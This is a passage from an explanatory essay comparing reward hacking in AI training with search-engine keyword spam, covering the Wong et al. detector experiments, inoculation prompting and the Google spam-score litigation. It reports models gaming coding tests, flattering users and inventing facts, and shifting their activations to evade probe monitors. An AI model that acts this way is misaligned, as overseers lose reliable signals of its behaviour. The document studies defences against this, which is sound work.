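| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84% | 11.1% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 70% |

The usual probe's recall was far below what it needed, and the Qwen judge's was just below, so gaming was advantageous from the start. The probe also produced more false positives than planned. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 5% of honest items in its own validation data, but on a new subject, programming, it flagged almost 10% of honest answers. At the sensitive setting, it flagged nearly 40% instead of the planned 10%.

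The table still doesn't show which detector will do best in training. The Qwen and GLM judges have almost identical rows, but a model trained against GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for one trained against Qwen. GLM is the more capable model and lost less accuracy as training went on. Wong and colleagues saw the same tendency across their judges, but they tested only four.

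Training made the detectors less accurate because the gamed answers changed. In three runs the researchers examined, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, which were not used in those runs, lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs. The model had adapted to weaknesses the judges shared, so replacing Qwen with one of the others at the end would have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

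The model adapted to the probe in two stages. At first it gamed the task in ways the probe had always missed. After gaming had become common, the model's internal activations shifted so that the probe gave gamed answers lower scores. The shift was concentrated around the layer the probe read, and a probe on a much earlier layer detected none of it. Contrary to some earlier research, the penalty alone produced this change, without the model ever having access to the probe.

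### Random and systematic mistakes

To find out how much of the failure was due to the detectors' error rates, the researchers built artificial detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping some of the correct labels at random. The 90% and 70% detectors suppressed gaming and preserved performance as well as the real probe and judge, or better, even where the real detectors had been more accurate before training.

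Which gamed answers a detector misses matters as well as how many. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 out of 100 gamed answers. One misses ten at random, while the other misses every answer written in a certain style. A model can't learn to exploit the random misses, but an answer in the overlooked style always earns the full 3.5 points, so training makes that style more common. Once all the gamed answers use it, the second detector's recall is zero. In the formula, q must therefore be the recall on the model's current output, which may be very different from the recall on a fixed test set.

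Adding randomness to a real detector would not solve the problem, because the detector would still have systematic blind spots. A developer can look for them before training by checking whether the items the detector misses have anything in common. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing detectors for robustness and for mistakes that don't follow a pattern, rather than for accuracy alone.

Better training data also helped. The researchers built another probe from gamed answers the model had produced in three earlier runs. It had 92% recall on test answers, compared with 51% for the general probe. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as the penalty, gaming never took hold and the model's activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed gaming in seven runs with new seeds, but the activations shifted about as much as with the general probe. A developer who looked only at the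 outputs would have missed this shift.

### An earlier pilot in which the probe worked

Wong, Engels and Nanda published a pilot of the programming experiment in December 2025 with more encouraging results. With no intervention, the trained model gamed about 79% of the test problems. With a probe penalty, no run contained more than three gamed answers out of the roughly 51,000 the model wrote during training.

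The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it did better than an artificial detector with 90% accuracy. Gaming took hold in one of the artificial detector's three runs, where a few gamed answers went unpenalized by chance at around step 50 and earned high rewards. In the later study, by contrast, random mistakes did less harm than a real detector's mistakes.

Chance may account for some of the difference, since the pilot had only three seeds per experiment. A penalty that fails in half of all runs will still succeed in all three one time in eight. The pilot's runs were also half as long, at 200 steps, but their length explains less than it might seem to, because the model in the later study got past the general probe within its first 200 steps.

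The most likely explanation is how closely each probe's training examples matched the trick. The probe that failed in the later study was trained on general examples of dishonesty, while the one trained on gamed programming answers suppressed gaming in every run, as the pilot's probe had. The pilot's researchers suggested that their probe might have detected early signs of gaming as well as gaming itself. That would also explain how it beat a more accurate detector, since some of its apparent mistakes would have discouraged the steps that lead to gaming.

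The pilot's LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave some protection when its verdicts led to a penalty. It caught 85% to 95% of gamed answers, although it was wrong about half the time. When the researchers used the same judge for screening instead, gaming took hold in two runs out of three.

### Penalising a flagged answer or leaving it out

Screening leaves flagged outputs out of training instead of penalising them. Suppose that of four answers to one problem, one is correct, one is gamed and two are wrong but not gamed, and the detector flags only the gamed one. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

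| Answer | No detector | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Gamed | +1.5 | −0.75 | Left out |
| Failed (two answers) | −1.5 each | −0.75 each | −1 each |

Without a detector, training encourages gaming as much as solving the problem. With the penalty, the gamed answer earns 0.5 points, the same as an honest failure, so training discourages both equally. With screening, training neither encourages nor discourages the gamed answer. Screening resembles Google's new approach in Europe in that gaming that the detector catches gains nothing but does no worse than not trying.

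In Wong and colleagues' experiments, screening with probes completely prevented the shift in the model's activations. That makes sense, because screening leaves flagged answers out of training, so a model gets no extra reward for lowering the probe's score on one unless the answer then passes unflagged. Gaming still developed in some runs, through cases the probe had missed from the start. Screening with LLM judges brought no benefit.

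Even when screening used perfect labels and removed every gamed answer, the model learned to game in four out of ten runs. This happened because an answer counted as gamed only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones. If the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, screening left the answer in, and training rewarded both.

A penalty can also miss these borderline answers, but in the pilot it worked better than screening when both used perfect labels. The penalty pushed the model away from gaming and, apparently, from related behaviour. A developer who screens should probably set the detector to remove borderline cases too. For the programming task, that means removing any answer that interferes with the tests, even if it is correct.

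### How much of the reward should come from the detector

The researchers measured the strength of a penalty by comparing it with the rest of the reward. For each answer in the first 20 training steps, before gaming emerged, they calculated

size of the penalty / (reward for compiling + reward for passing the tests)

and took the average. As a rough illustration, a model that solves 20% of the problems earns about 1.1 points per answer. If the detector flags 10% of its answers at a cost of 3 points each, the average penalty is 0.3, about a quarter of the other rewards. If it flags 40%, the average penalty is 1.2, and the model has more to gain from avoiding flags than from anything else it does.

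Stronger signals suppressed gaming more reliably, with a correlation of −0.65 between signal strength and gaming. Penalties that were light or rarely applied did not reduce gaming. This fits the break-even formula, in which halving the usual penalty makes gaming increase net reward even against a perfect detector. In those runs, the model didn't need to evade the detector because gaming the tests still yielded more reward after the occasional penalty.

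But stronger signals also correlated with larger shifts in the model's activations. This correlation was weaker, at −0.24 (a negative shift means lower probe scores), but statistically significant. The riskiest arrangement was a penalty proportional to the detector's score, which gives the model a small reward for each small reduction in the score instead of rewarding it only for getting below a threshold. When the researchers also doubled the penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the model stopped solving problems and gave wrong answers that the detector did not flag. Collapse was rare overall, at 12 of 670 runs, and two of those had nothing to do with a detector.

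A single run with the sensitive probe shows how this can go unnoticed. At first the probe flagged about 60% of answers, though the model was not gaming the tests. Over 400 steps the flags fell almost to zero and gaming never appeared, so the penalty seemed to have worked. The researchers then tested the probe on gamed answers from other runs and found that its recall had fallen from 89% before this training to 48%. The model had learned to avoid false flags in a way that also made real gaming harder to detect.

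That run also shows a limit of the break-even formula. At the sensitive setting, the formula gives a break-even recall above 100%, so gaming should have increased the model's reward throughout, yet the model never learned to do it. The false positive rate changed from its starting level, and a model may never discover a trick that would raise its reward if its first few attempts are penalized. The formula is best used as a warning before training. If a detector's recall on existing examples is below break-even, the developer should not expect it to do better once the model starts to adapt.

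### Making honest work pay more

A developer can also reduce the advantage of gaming by raising H, the reward for honest work. The simplest way is to include problems the model can already solve some of the time. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of 992 programming problems. The break-even figures below again assume a penalty of 3 and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Problem set | Solved before training | Average honest reward | Break-even recall |
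|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 1.64 | 72% |
| Easy | 49% | 1.97 | 61% |

Even the artificial detector with 90% accuracy would only start at break-even on the hard set, while a detector with 61% recall would be enough on the easy set.

Without any detector, all the runs on the hard set ended in gaming, compared with only 60% on the easy set. When gaming appeared on the easy set, it did so about 70 steps later on average. The researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to see whether gaming was just slow to appear, and found almost no change.

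The formula alone can't explain those results, because with no detector a gamed answer earns more than an average honest one on every set. The way training compares answers probably also matters. If 15 of the 16 answers to an easy problem are correct, a gamed answer earns the same 3.5 points as they do, so training barely favours it. If all the others fail, its score is far above theirs, and training strongly favours it.

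This has a drawback, since developers train models on hard problems to teach them things they can't yet do. In this study, the benefit outweighed the drawback. Among models that gamed the tests, those trained on easy problems scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems, perhaps because they had lost less of their earlier ability.

Search engines can't make honest publishing easier in the way an AI developer can choose easier problems, but any change that helps useful pages rank better gives site owners a similar incentive to publish honestly.

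### The improved designs on medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from programming to the other two tasks. They set the detectors to catch more gaming, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable LLM judge or switched the probe from a penalty to screening.

In the medical task, half the patients' suggestions were right and half were wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would earn 1 point for each right suggestion and 0.5 for each wrong one, or 0.75 on average. Before training, the model gave the doctor's answer to only 25% of the standard questions, so agreeing earned about three times as much as ignoring the patient. It gave the doctor's answer to 56% of the easier questions, so agreeing had a much smaller advantage there. Answering correctly every time would have earned even more, but the model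 often could not produce the right answer.

The first detectors were unlikely to overcome this. The probe caught 18% of the gamed medical answers and the judge 14%. The probe did not change the rate of gaming, and the judge reduced it somewhat. With the improvements, the probe cut gaming by 22.4 percentage points and the judge by 23.2, both to the level of a model trained with no incentive to flatter. The judge did not affect accuracy, and the probe reduced it by 1.2 points.

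The improved probe achieved this while flagging 48% of honest answers in its test data. Penalizing that many honest answers would have made honest work much less rewarding. Screening only removes the flagged answers from training, so the model learns from fewer examples, which were evidently enough here.

Biographies were harder. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The detail score rises with the number of facts, and the accuracy score is the share of facts that a Wikipedia extract supported.

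| Model | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained with normal weight on detail | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Double weight, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Double weight, first probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The improved judge eliminated nearly all the gaming, though the biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained with the normal weights. The improved probe barely helped. It caught 68% of false biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and easier subjects made it slightly worse, so these remedies do not work in every case.

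The total score was misleading. Even with detail back at its normal weight, the model with no detector scored 1.46, while the one trained with the improved judge scored 1.25, because the many invented facts raised the detail score more than they lowered the accuracy score. Fixing the weights was probably the best remedy in this case. Wong and colleagues say that better detectors can't replace careful task design, and that none of their methods removed gaming entirely without affecting performance.

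The experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers knew about and could measure. A developer training a large model usually doesn't know about a new loophole and can't measure it. A larger model might also adapt in more sophisticated ways, and the experiments don't show whether the improved designs would still work against it.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

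Another approach changes what the model learns from gaming instead of trying to stop it. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then removes this instruction when people use the model. The model may still take the shortcut in training, but it is then following instructions. Developers hope that training will link the shortcut to the permission, making the model less likely to take it, or to break other rules, without permission.

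Models that learn to game a metric may also start breaking other rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied models that learned to game programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They found that inoculation prompting reduced the misbehavior in those other situations. The prompting therefore limits the damage from gaming that a detector misses, which a penalty can't do.

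It is less dependable as a way to prevent gaming. The December 2025 pilot tried several such instructions in the programming task. In some runs, the model gamed the task little once the researchers removed the instruction, but in others it learned the shortcut almost completely. The wording that best prevented gaming also harmed the model's programming the most. A developer could combine permission with screening, but would have to test the combination because neither study did.

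The method has no useful counterpart in search. A site owner who heard that Google allowed keyword stuffing would do more of it. After Google withdrew permission, the owner would stop only if stuffing no longer worked.

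## How much websites and models can learn about the detector

Heavier penalties give site owners and models more reason to evade the detector, which is easier if they know how it works. Google therefore publishes its spam policies but keeps its spam scores and the details of its ranking formulas secret. A US court has ordered Google to share some of this information with rivals, and Google has had to explain publicly why it thinks secrecy matters.

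### The order to share spam scores

In *United States v. Google*, the trial court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive agreements with phone makers and other companies that distribute search engines. The agreements brought Google far more queries than its rivals received, and it used the data to improve its results. To narrow that gap, the federal and state governments suing Google asked for data on every page in its index, including scores for popularity, quality and spam.

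The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted part of the request that September, but Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google share the popularity and quality scores. He compared a top-level ranking signal to the capstone of a pyramid, resting on layers of smaller signals. Some of the bottom layer may come from users' clicks, but much of what lies above it is Google's own engineering. The plaintiffs had also failed to show how much the popularity score depended on user data. Google had argued that rivals could use the two scores to reverse engineer its rankings. Mehta did not decide that point because he had already refused on other grounds.

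Mehta did include the spam score in the order, because it would help rivals avoid worthless pages when collecting pages for their own indexes. Gabriel Weinberg of the search engine DuckDuckGo testified that his company would use the scores to "plug holes" and to choose which sites to visit first. Mehta conceded in a footnote that the evidence did not show how much the spam score relied on user data. A similar gap had counted against sharing the popularity score. He thought the order would reveal little of Google's proprietary technology, and noted that Google had shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement.

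Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025), each qualifying rival receives one snapshot of data from Google's web index, with no later updates. For every page in the index, the snapshot lists the address, any duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited the page, its spam score and a marker for device type. Rivals may not share or sell the data without permission from the court or a technical committee that helps enforce the judgment.

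Rivals must also meet security standards and qualify again every year. The plaintiffs had proposed audits instead of yearly checks, but Mehta explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that misuse would probably have happened before anyone had a reason to start an audit.

### Whether spammers could use the scores

In January 2026 Google asked the court to suspend the disclosures during its appeal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the supporting affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. She considered a leak or breach realistic because the data would be valuable. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and replace the content with spam, and leaked scores would show them which sites Google considered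 low risk.

This attack doesn't require knowing how Google calculates the scores. Suppose a spammer can buy any of 1,000 neglected sites for $500 each, and Google trusts 100 of them enough to overlook spam there for a while. A spammer who can see the scores pays $500 for a trusted site, while one who can't has to buy about ten sites, for about $5,000, to get one that Google trusts.

A spammer might also use the scores to work out the method behind them. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim mentioned an earlier leak of documents that named parts of the ranking system, according to notes of a 2025 call published by the US Department of Justice. The documents did not give the curves and thresholds, but Kim thought data would probably reveal them. Someone with spam scores for millions of pages could measure how often each page repeats its main keyword and see where the scores rise. If pages with a keyword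 share of 11% typically score 20 and those at 13% score 70, there is probably a threshold near 12%. The site owners who probed the Florida update could experiment only on their own pages.

Kim also said that Google builds most of its signals by hand so that engineers can see what has gone wrong and fix it. Signals simple enough for engineers to repair are probably also easier for outsiders to reconstruct. Kim was more worried about competitors than spammers, though, and both he and Reid work for Google, which wants to keep the data.

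In May 2025, eight months before Reid's affidavit, the plaintiffs argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that sharing the index data posed no real risk of reverse engineering. Google would hand over a specific set of facts about each page but keep its crawling technology and most of its annotations. Google's expert, James Allan, had testified that user data could help a rival improve its search engine, but not that the rival could match Google. On the risk of a breach, the plaintiffs argued that likely recipients had security comparable to Google's and that encryption could protect the transfers. Mehta took a similar view of the data on users' searches and clicks, calling Google's concern that rivals would mimic its rankings "overstated".

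These arguments only partly answer Reid. A spammer only has to get one page past one score, not reproduce a large system with many signals as a rival copying Google would. But Reid went too far when she wrote that outside knowledge of a spam signal "eliminates the value" of it. The BM25 formula is public, and its cap on repeated words still makes keyword stuffing less effective. The snapshot will also become outdated as Google changes its scoring, although Google will keep trusting many of the same sites for some time. The risk depends mainly on how likely a leak is, which is hard to estimate before any rival has the data.

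### The state of the appeal

Mehta denied the suspension on May 7, 2026, but left Google free to ask again. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he agreed with the plaintiffs that the data sharing was still months away. He wrote that neither the court nor the parties had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" the sharing might cause.

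On May 22, Google also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse the ruling that it broke the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The governments want the court to uphold that ruling. They also want it to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

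The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the governments filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21. Both sides have asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins on the main question, the order to share spam scores will presumably be overturned along with the rest of the judgment.

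### Making experiments less informative

Even if the scores stay secret, a site owner can change a page and watch its rank. *Ranking documents* (2012), a Google patent by Ross Koningstein, describes a way to make such experiments less useful. When a change to a page would give it a new rank, the system first applies a transition period, during which the rank may stay the same, move in the wrong direction or vary at random.

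A spammer who adds keywords and sees the page's ranking fall may conclude that the keywords hurt it and remove them. One who sees no change may add more. Koningstein points out in the patent that these reactions can help the search engine identify spammers. The patent is evidence that Google had thought about how spammers learn, but not that it ever used the method.

Random variation is a greater obstacle for someone with few pages. Suppose stuffing improves a page's position by 5 places, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 10 places. The owner of one page can't tell a real improvement from chance. But a spammer with 100 similar pages can stuff 50, leave the other 50 alone and compare the averages. The standard error of the difference is

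√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 places,

so an improvement of 5 places would stand out. A small business that has just fixed an honest mistake, on the other hand, would have to wait to find out whether the correction worked.

A model in training is in a similar position to the spammer with 100 pages. A developer could add random variation to the penalties, but training combines the results of many answers, so most of the variation would average out. Delaying the penalties would slow down training without hiding anything from the model, because the algorithm cannot learn from an answer until it has the reward.

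### Setting a rule that everyone knows

An operator can also assume that secrecy will fail and choose a rule that still works when everyone knows it. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, treats this as a game between a jury and a contestant. In one example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well, but parents who know the rule can buy books to meet it.

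The jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives each contestant +1 for a pass or −1 for a fail. The contestant starts with features x and can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y). He or she chooses the y that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y).

Passing instead of failing raises f by 2, so a contestant will accept a cost of up to 2 to pass. The jury wants to give as many contestants as possible the result their original features deserve, and it can anticipate their reactions when it chooses the rule.

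Suppose the only feature is a quality score, and people with a true quality of 5 or more deserve to pass. Each faked point lowers a person's payoff by 1 and passing raises it by 2, so anyone can fake up to 2 points to pass without ending up worse off. In the table, people do this whenever it lets them pass.

| True quality | Highest score after faking | Bar at 5 | Bar at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Passes, wrongly | Fails |
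| 4 | 6 | Passes, wrongly | Fails |
| 5 | 7 | Passes | Passes after faking 2 points |
| 6 | 8 | Passes | Passes after faking 1 point |
| 7 | 9 | Passes | Passes |

Raising the bar to 7 gives everyone the right result, but honest people with a true quality between 5 and 7 now also have to fake to pass. Similarly, if a search engine expects stuffing and raises its standard for word counts, the owner of the tortoise guide would have to repeat "tortoise" more often to keep up with the lamp seller, even if the guide already deserves to rank well.

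Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as in this example, where the cost is the number of points added. They prove that when costs can take any form, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Raising the threshold also works here only because everyone can fake the same amount. If spammers can fake 4 points and honest owners none, a spam page with a true quality of 2 can score 6, above an honest page at 5. Any threshold low enough to admit the honest page also admits the spam page, so the operator needs a different signal.

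In AI training, faking also gets easier over time. A model may need many attempts to find a trick, but once training has reinforced it, the model can repeat it with almost no effort. If the model could fake 2 points at first and 4 later, a developer would have to keep raising the passing score, and more of the honest answers would fail. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model discourages such tricks, but it also discourages real improvements.

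### When secrecy causes more mistakes

Complete secrecy would work in this example, because nobody would fake a score they didn't know mattered. The operator could leave the bar at 5, and everyone would get the right result without extra effort. In practice, people usually know something about the rule, and partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied people who cannot see the rule but can see how it treated some others, and who try to guess it from those results. They define

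price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when it is published.

If the price is positive, secrecy causes more mistakes than it prevents.

Suppose the operator sets the bar at 7 to allow for faking but keeps it secret. A woman with a true quality of 5.5 concludes from her friends' results that the bar is at 5, so she fakes nothing and fails. A man of the same quality guesses that the bar is at 8, decides that reaching it isn't worth it, and fails too. Both would have passed if the operator had published the bar.

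Secrecy must do more harm than good when the wrong guesses it causes change more than twice as many results as the published rule gets wrong. The rule can only pass or fail someone, so each changed result either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 4% of people, and secrecy changes the result for 10%. At most 4 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 6 must be new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. Ghalme and colleagues prove a condition of this kind.

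This is a strong argument against hiding a rule that assumes people will fake, but a weaker one against hiding a rule that assumes they won't, because publishing that rule would invite faking. It also matters who guesses wrong about a hidden rule. In search, small site owners are more likely to do so than professional spammers, who have more practice and more pages to test.

A compromise is to publish the standard and hide the measurements, much as Google does. Honest site owners can learn from its policies not to fill a page with repeated city names, but the policies don't disclose how many names would trigger the detector, which would help spammers evade it.

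### Five differences between websites and models

Training can adapt a model to a detector even if the detector's rules and code are secret and the model has no information that the detector exists. Each penalty makes answers like the penalised one less likely, so the model's answers gradually come to reflect what the detector flags and what it misses. The search engines' experience is therefore only a partial guide to this problem.

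| | Website | Model in training | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Often slow, and mixed with other changes in rank | A reward for every answer used in training | Search engine |
| Effect of a penalty | Lowers the page but leaves the owner free to choose a response | Changes the model itself | Depends on what the model learns |
| What the gamer can lose | Visitors, income and reputation | Nothing outside training | Search engine |
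| Rerunning or rolling back | Rankings can go back, but owners remember what they learned | An earlier copy of the model has none of the later lessons | AI developer |
| Independent measure of quality | Ratings and user behaviour, both imperfect | Good for some tasks and poor for others | Depends on the task |

Secrecy is much less useful to an AI developer than to a search engine because models get feedback much faster than site owners do. In Wong and colleagues' programming experiments, the model wrote 102,400 answers in a run. A site owner who tried one change a week would need almost 2,000 years to run that many experiments. Detailed feedback also reveals more about the detector, but developers can withhold some of that detail by basing the penalty on a simple flag instead of the detector's score.

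The operator of a public benchmark has more control, because the people gaming it are other developers. The operator can limit each developer to a few submissions a month and publish only rounded scores, which makes it harder for developers to find out what the detector missed.

The second difference is that a penalty in training can make the model itself less likely to game a score, even where no detector is in use. A search engine can't do this to a site owner, who still knows how to stuff keywords after a page drops in the rankings and may do it again elsewhere. But the same penalty can also teach the model to evade the detector, as it did in several of Wong and colleagues' experiments.

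Search engines can deter stuffing with weaker detectors when site owners fear a penalty. Suppose an established shop earns $50,000 a year from its website, stuffing would add $2,000, and Google catches 5% of stuffers and removes their sites from search results for a year. The expected loss is about $2,500, so stuffing doesn't pay even though the detector misses 95% of stuffers. A spammer with a disposable $500 site risks an average of only $25, so the penalty deters them much less.

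A model has no business to protect, so a penalty affects it only by changing it during training. A detector that flagged 5% of gamed answers would barely slow the gaming unless the penalty were very large. Some models may be able to reason about penalties they have read about but never received, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that. Companies that publish benchmark scores do have reputations to lose, so the threat of exposure should deter them roughly as it deters an established shop.

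A model has no business to lose, so a developer can try out a detector that would be too harsh for a search engine. A false positive in training may make the model worse, but it doesn't cost a merchant its Christmas sales.

The AI developer's clearest advantage is that it can start again. Google can reverse a ranking change, but it can't make site owners forget what they learned from it. A developer who discovers gaming can return to a copy of the model saved before the gaming began, repair the detector and train again. This takes time and computing power, and the developer may also have to clean the training data, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

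A developer who repeats training runs can also pass information about the detector to the final model through their choices. Suppose 8 of 20 runs end in gaming and the detector catches 6 of them. Discarding those 6 leaves 14 runs, 2 of them gamed, so the gamed share falls from 40% to 14%. That is an improvement, but the detector can't recognise either of the remaining gamed models. If the developer keeps adjusting the set-up until the flags stop, the result may be an honest model or one whose gaming the detector misses, even if training never included a penalty.

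Telling these two apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the detector. Search engines can use human raters, complaints and the behaviour of many users, though a convincing page can fool people. AI developers have better measures for some tasks. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and developers can run a program on tests that the model has never seen. For medical advice or an essay, a developer may have only expert opinion, which is slow and expensive to collect, or another LLM judge, which may share the first judge's weaknesses.

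A developer who uses such a measure as a held-out check must not use it to train models or to choose between runs. Training reveals a lot about any detector that sets penalties, so the developer probably gains more from protecting one good test this way than from hiding the detector's code.

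## Measuring whether detection keeps pace

A detector may flag fewer outputs than it used to because the model has stopped gaming its score or because the detector now misses the gaming. To tell which, evaluators need to measure true quality with a held-out check, the detector's recall on new examples of gaming, and how long each detector improvement keeps working.

### An audit by hand

Suppose a developer draws a random sample of 200 outputs before training and has people read them all. The readers judge 50 to be gamed, and the detector has flagged 45 of those. Later in training, the developer draws another 200. The readers again judge 50 to be gamed, but the detector has flagged only 30 of them.

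| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed outputs, by hand count | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged by the detector | 45 | 30 |
| Missed | 5 | 20 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Gaming is as common as before, and four times as many gamed outputs now escape detection. But the number of flags has fallen by a third, so a developer who looked only at flags might think gaming was declining. If the break-even recall is 75%, as it was in Wong and colleagues' programming task, gaming has also become worthwhile.

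With only 50 gamed outputs in each sample, chance can move the recall by several points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. A fall of 30 points is almost certainly real, but a fall of 10 could easily be chance.

The second sample has to be new, because the detector's recall on the first 200 outputs would still be 90%.

Reading 200 outputs is enough here because a quarter of them are gamed. If only 1% were, the sample would contain about two gamed outputs, and the developer would do better to sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Suppose the detector flags 100 of 10,000 outputs, and readers confirm that 80 of these are gamed. They also read 300 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs and find 2 gamed ones, which suggests that the detector missed about 66. The estimated recall is 80/(80 + 66), or 55%. But finding 2 in 300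 is consistent with about 8 to 240 missed cases, so the true recall could be anywhere from 25% to 91%. To narrow that range, the readers would have to read thousands of unflagged outputs.

Readers can be fooled too, so the developer also needs a held-out check. Suppose a coding model's pass rate on its training tests rises from 70% to 85%, while its pass rate on hidden tests of the same features rises from 66% to 67%. The proxy gap has widened from −0.04 to −0.18. If the detector flagged almost nothing during that time, it is probably missing something. The developer then has reason to look for a trick, although the hidden tests don't identify it.

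Suppose the developer repairs the detector, raising its recall from 60% back to 90%. New audits then measure recall at 86% after 500 training steps, 80% after 1,000 and 75% after 1,500, when half of the gain is gone. If recall keeps falling in the same way and the developer needs 3,000 steps to find and fix each new blind spot, the detector will be below break-even half the time.

### A year of searches for product reviews

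Outsiders can measure how much spam reaches search results, but they can't calculate Google's recall because Google does not publish a list of the pages it flags. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) saved the top 20 results for each of 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this on August 24, 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until September 19, 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial ranking updates.

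Product reviews attract spam because a site can earn commission when a customer buys through its affiliate links, which identify the site that sent them. The researchers counted pages with at least one such link. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with BM25, and examined a large general collection of web pages.

| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links |
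|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| General web collection | 2.35% |

Respectable newspapers use affiliate links, so a link by itself is not evidence of gaming. But every page the researchers inspected that had more than 100 affiliate links came from a spam site.

ChatNoir's old formula returned fewer of these pages than Google. One likely reason is that nobody optimises pages for ChatNoir, just as nobody can train a model on a test that its developer has kept out of training. ChatNoir was also worse at the task, as only 39% of its results looked like reviews, compared with 54% of Google's. Some of the difference therefore comes from ChatNoir finding fewer of the pages that carry such links.

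Bevendorff and colleagues also looked for keyword stuffing by measuring how often the words in a page's headings recurred in its text. They expected higher-ranked pages to repeat their heading words more, but on average those pages repeated them less, even though they were longer and more repetitive overall and had more affiliate links. A detector that checked only for repeated topic keywords would have been looking for a tactic that successful pages no longer relied on. The researchers could not use these averages to predict how any one page would rank.

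Google's updates removed spam. Several spam sites vanished from the results immediately or within about two weeks, and two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest combined effect. The researchers also tracked the 95th percentile of affiliate links, the number that only one page in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, it dropped after September 2022 and again after an update in February 2023, then dipped slightly after another in April, but it rose gradually between updates.

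The researchers called the effect of Google's updates "mostly short-lived" but did not say how many weeks it lasted. A precise figure would have been hard to give because they collected data two weeks apart and several updates came close together. A return of affiliate links also does not show that the same owners had learned to evade the detector, since new sites may have replaced the old ones.

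Over the whole year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam. Bing's 95th percentile fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023 but remained fairly high. The pages' vocabulary also became less varied in all the search engines that year, which the researchers took as a sign that the writing had not improved. They did not ask searchers whether the pages had helped, so they had no direct measure of quality.

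Counting spam by hand was difficult too. Two of the researchers independently sorted the most common sites into categories such as magazines, content farms and spam, and they agreed on 76% of them. They disagreed mostly about whether a site was a content farm or something better or worse. That much disagreement would matter in the hypothetical audit above, whose result depends entirely on readers agreeing about which 50 outputs are gamed.

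In Gizmodo's *You're Not Imagining It*, a Google spokesperson said that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of search. The spokesperson added that the study itself found Google had improved and was doing better than its rivals. These statements are accurate, but a comparison with Bing doesn't show whether Google was keeping up with spammers. The pattern of drops and recoveries suggests that Google had to keep intervening to hold its position.

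### Google's spam updates in 2026

Google's automated spam detection runs all the time. Google calls a notable improvement to it a "spam update", which may help it catch new types of spam. Google's status dashboard lists four spam updates for 2026 and one for 2025.

| Update began | Time to roll out | Days since the previous spam update began |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | 19 hours 30 minutes | 210 |
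| June 24 | 2 days 1 hour | 92 |
| August 18 | 2 days 16 hours | 55 |
| September 24 | 13 days 16 hours | 37 |

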